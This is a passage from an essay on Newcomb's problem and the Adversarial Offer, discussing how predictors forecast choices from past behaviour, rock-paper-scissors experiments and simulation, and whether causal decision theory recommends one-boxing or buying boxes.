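The comparison works best for someone who plans beforehand to change her mind, because the predictor may detect the plan. It works less well for someone who had no such plan, and Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. It also doesn't fit a predictor who predicts from people's groups, since in the example above a person can abandon one-boxing at the last moment without leaving the second group. And a common cause is not generally a reason to act. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, most people on both sides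 of the debate think that someone may still smoke.

### Forecasts from past choices

Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a seller who is right only slightly more than half the time can still profit from followers of CDT if she lowers the prize to just above $2. If she is right 51% of the time and the prize is $2.02, she makes about a cent per sale on average, so she needs about 27,000 sales for a 95% chance of being ahead. If she is right 55% of the time and the prize is $2.10, she averages 5.5 cents per sale and needs about 1,000 sales.

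Experiments with repeated rock-paper-scissors suggest what accuracy is realistic. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) paid 52 students to play 300 rounds each against a program. The program ran five or ten simple models side by side. One predicted the student's next move from the last move, another from the last two, and so on. In each round, the program used the model that had done best over the previous five or ten rounds. It beat more than 95% of the students. On average it won 36 or 37 more rounds than it lost, depending on the version, and against one student it won 198 rounds and lost 47.

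In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,370 volunteers online for games of the same length. Their program learned during play, using both sides' last two moves. They excluded people who did not seem engaged, such as those who spent less than 0.6 seconds on each round. The remaining 298 lost an average of 15.4 more rounds than they won (standard deviation 28.1), so some probably finished well ahead of the program.

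If wrong forecasts led to draws and losses equally often, the program that faced the students was right a little over 41% of the time, and the one that faced the volunteers about 37%. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. To see what this would be worth to a seller, imagine that she offers three boxes, sells the buyer at most one for $1, and puts a prize in every box she does not expect him to take. By the same reasoning as with two boxes, a follower of CDT must think at least one box at least two-thirds likely to be full, so any prize above $1.50 tempts him. If she is right with probability a, she profits on average from any prize below

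$1/(1 − a)

which is about $1.69 at 41% and $1.58 at 37%. Even the weaker program would therefore be good enough, if it could predict purchases as well as it predicted moves.

That is a big assumption, because both programs could learn from up to 299 earlier rounds, while a buyer who meets the seller once gives her no record to study. Arai and colleagues cite research in which people played more randomly when they first met an opponent. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, players who faced opponents with no pattern to exploit reacted to wins and losses roughly at random as a group, apart from a slight preference for rock. However, that experiment tested for only a few patterns, and the programs may have used others.

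Playing against a person may also make some people harder to predict. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) measured the complexity of nine people's sequences of moves. Nobody scored above 84 against a random-number generator, but in 108 matches between people, a few of the 216 sequences exceeded 84. With only nine participants, this is weak evidence about people in general.

Arai and colleagues also found that a switch can defeat a program that relies on past behaviour. For a while, a player might follow each win with the move that beats the one she just used. When she abruptly adopts a different rule, what the program last learned about her no longer helps it predict her moves. Such switches coincided with a sharp recovery in the players' results. The benefit is temporary because the program learns the new rule, and she has to switch again.

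In a repeated Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent wants the predictor to notice her switch quickly. Suppose he forecasts whichever choice she has made more often in the last five rounds. If she has always taken both boxes and now starts taking only the opaque box, she finds it empty three times, which costs her $3,000, and then wins $1 million in every round. She can do this while still following CDT, because her early choices cause his later forecasts. Under CDT, she would even take both boxes in two rounds out of every five, since three one-box choices are enough to keep the opaque box full.

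### Forecasts from simulating the agent

Neal thinks a predictor that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail, along with the room where they deliberate, because a choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a mind is a mind. The simulated agent would then be conscious, and she could not tell that she was simulated.

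An agent who knows how this predictor works therefore has to consider two possibilities:

1. She is the real agent. The boxes are already full or empty, and leaving the transparent one costs her $1,000.
2. She is the simulation. If she takes one box, this causes the predictor to put the million in the real agent's opaque box.

If she thinks these equally likely and cares about what the real agent wins, the advantage of taking one box is

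0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This calculation uses CDT. The agent doesn't have to bind herself, follow a resolution or adopt a rule, because she can conclude that she should take one box by weighing her options in the ordinary way. A late change of mind wouldn't make the prediction wrong, since the simulation would have gone through the same change before the predictor filled the boxes.

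The argument seems to extend to transparent boxes if the predictor shows the simulated agent a million dollars and watches what she does. People who would take both boxes hardly ever see a real million. An agent who sees a million dollars and is inclined to take both boxes should therefore suspect that she is the simulation, and that taking both will leave the real box empty.

She doesn't need to think that she is as likely to be the simulation as not. If her credence that she is the simulation is s, she should take one box when

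s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

that is, when s is above about 0.001. Someone who gave functionalism only a 1% chance would still have reason to take one box. But this low threshold also threatens Neal's advice about the predictor who sorts people into groups. An agent should take both boxes there only if she is more than 99.9% sure that nobody is simulating her. Neal deals only with agents who know which method the predictor uses, and leaves aside those who merely suspect a simulation.

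Neal considers several objections. One is that a simulated agent might not care what the real one wins, since her own existence will probably end once she has chosen. CDT would then recommend taking both boxes, because her choice would matter to her only if she were real. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, since she has the real agent's thoughts and can't be sure that she isn't the real agent. By the same arithmetic, she would need to care only a thousandth as much about the real agent's money as about her own for CDT to recommend taking one box.

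One might also deny that a simulation is conscious. An agent who knows she is conscious would then know she is real, and Neal would treat the predictor like one who uses categories. One might instead object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent is supposed to know that the boxes are already full or empty. Neal accepts that the rules could be read that way, but thinks that a Newcomb's problem with near-perfect forecasts would then be impossible.

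Physics may rule out an exact simulation, because quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy a person's complete physical state without disturbing it. A less exact copy might do, but Neal suspects that some people's decisions depend on such fine details that even a very good simulation would often choose differently. If the copy were so poor that the simulated agent noticed something was wrong, she could take one box while the real agent, noticing nothing, took both, and the prediction would be wrong.

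Neal's claim that great accuracy requires a conscious simulation is plausible for people whose thoughts vary a lot, but others may be easy to predict without one. If, as Soares suggested, an agent can keep her moods and passing thoughts out of a decision, a predictor could forecast it very accurately without creating anybody who might wonder whether she was real. The agent would then have no causal reason to take one box, so CDT would again recommend taking both. Neal thinks functional decision theory could do better than CDT only in the middle ground between sorting people into groups and creating a conscious copy, and he does not know whether there is much of it.

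### Programs whose code the seller has read

A program is much easier to copy than a person. Neal notes that if a program deliberates in an artificial environment, with no input from outside, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster computer and learn the original's choice in advance with certainty. He does not assume that the right choice for such a program is the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether running the program twice would create two minds or one.

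Some followers of CDT might say that the seller could never predict a buyer who truly followed their theory. They would then have to say that no deterministic program can follow CDT, since the seller can predict such a program perfectly once she has its source code. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that conclusion unsatisfactory. Neal's idea that a wavering buyer would be unpredictable doesn't help the program, since the seller can run it and see what it finally chooses. Because her prediction is never wrong, the program loses a dollar whenever it buys a box, so the Adversarial Offer alone guarantees a loss.

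Whether a switch affects the forecast depends on where the switch comes from. If the program's own code leads it to adopt "never buy", the seller foresees this, fills both boxes and sells nothing. If an engineer installs the rule after the seller has read the code, her forecast is about the old program, but the new one still loses nothing by refusing to buy. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an engineer who replaces a two-boxing program with a one-boxing one after the predictor has read the code will find the opaque box empty.

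Neal's argument about simulations does not seem to give the program a causal reason to refuse the seller's boxes, even though the program could be the copy that the seller is testing. Neal does not apply the argument to this case. Suppose the program follows CDT, values only the real buyer's money, thinks it is equally likely to be the real buyer or the copy, and is sure that both will refuse. If it is the real buyer, both boxes are full, and buying one would gain $2. If it is the copy, buying a box would make the seller leave that box empty, but this would lose no money because the real buyer will refuse anyway. Buying is therefore worth $1 on average, and refusing is worth nothing.

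Being sure that both will buy the first box doesn't lead to a stable choice either, because the second box then looks better. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT has a lasting reason to take one box because it might be the simulation. Against the seller, the same possibility only halves the program's expected gain from breaking "never buy", from $2 to $1.
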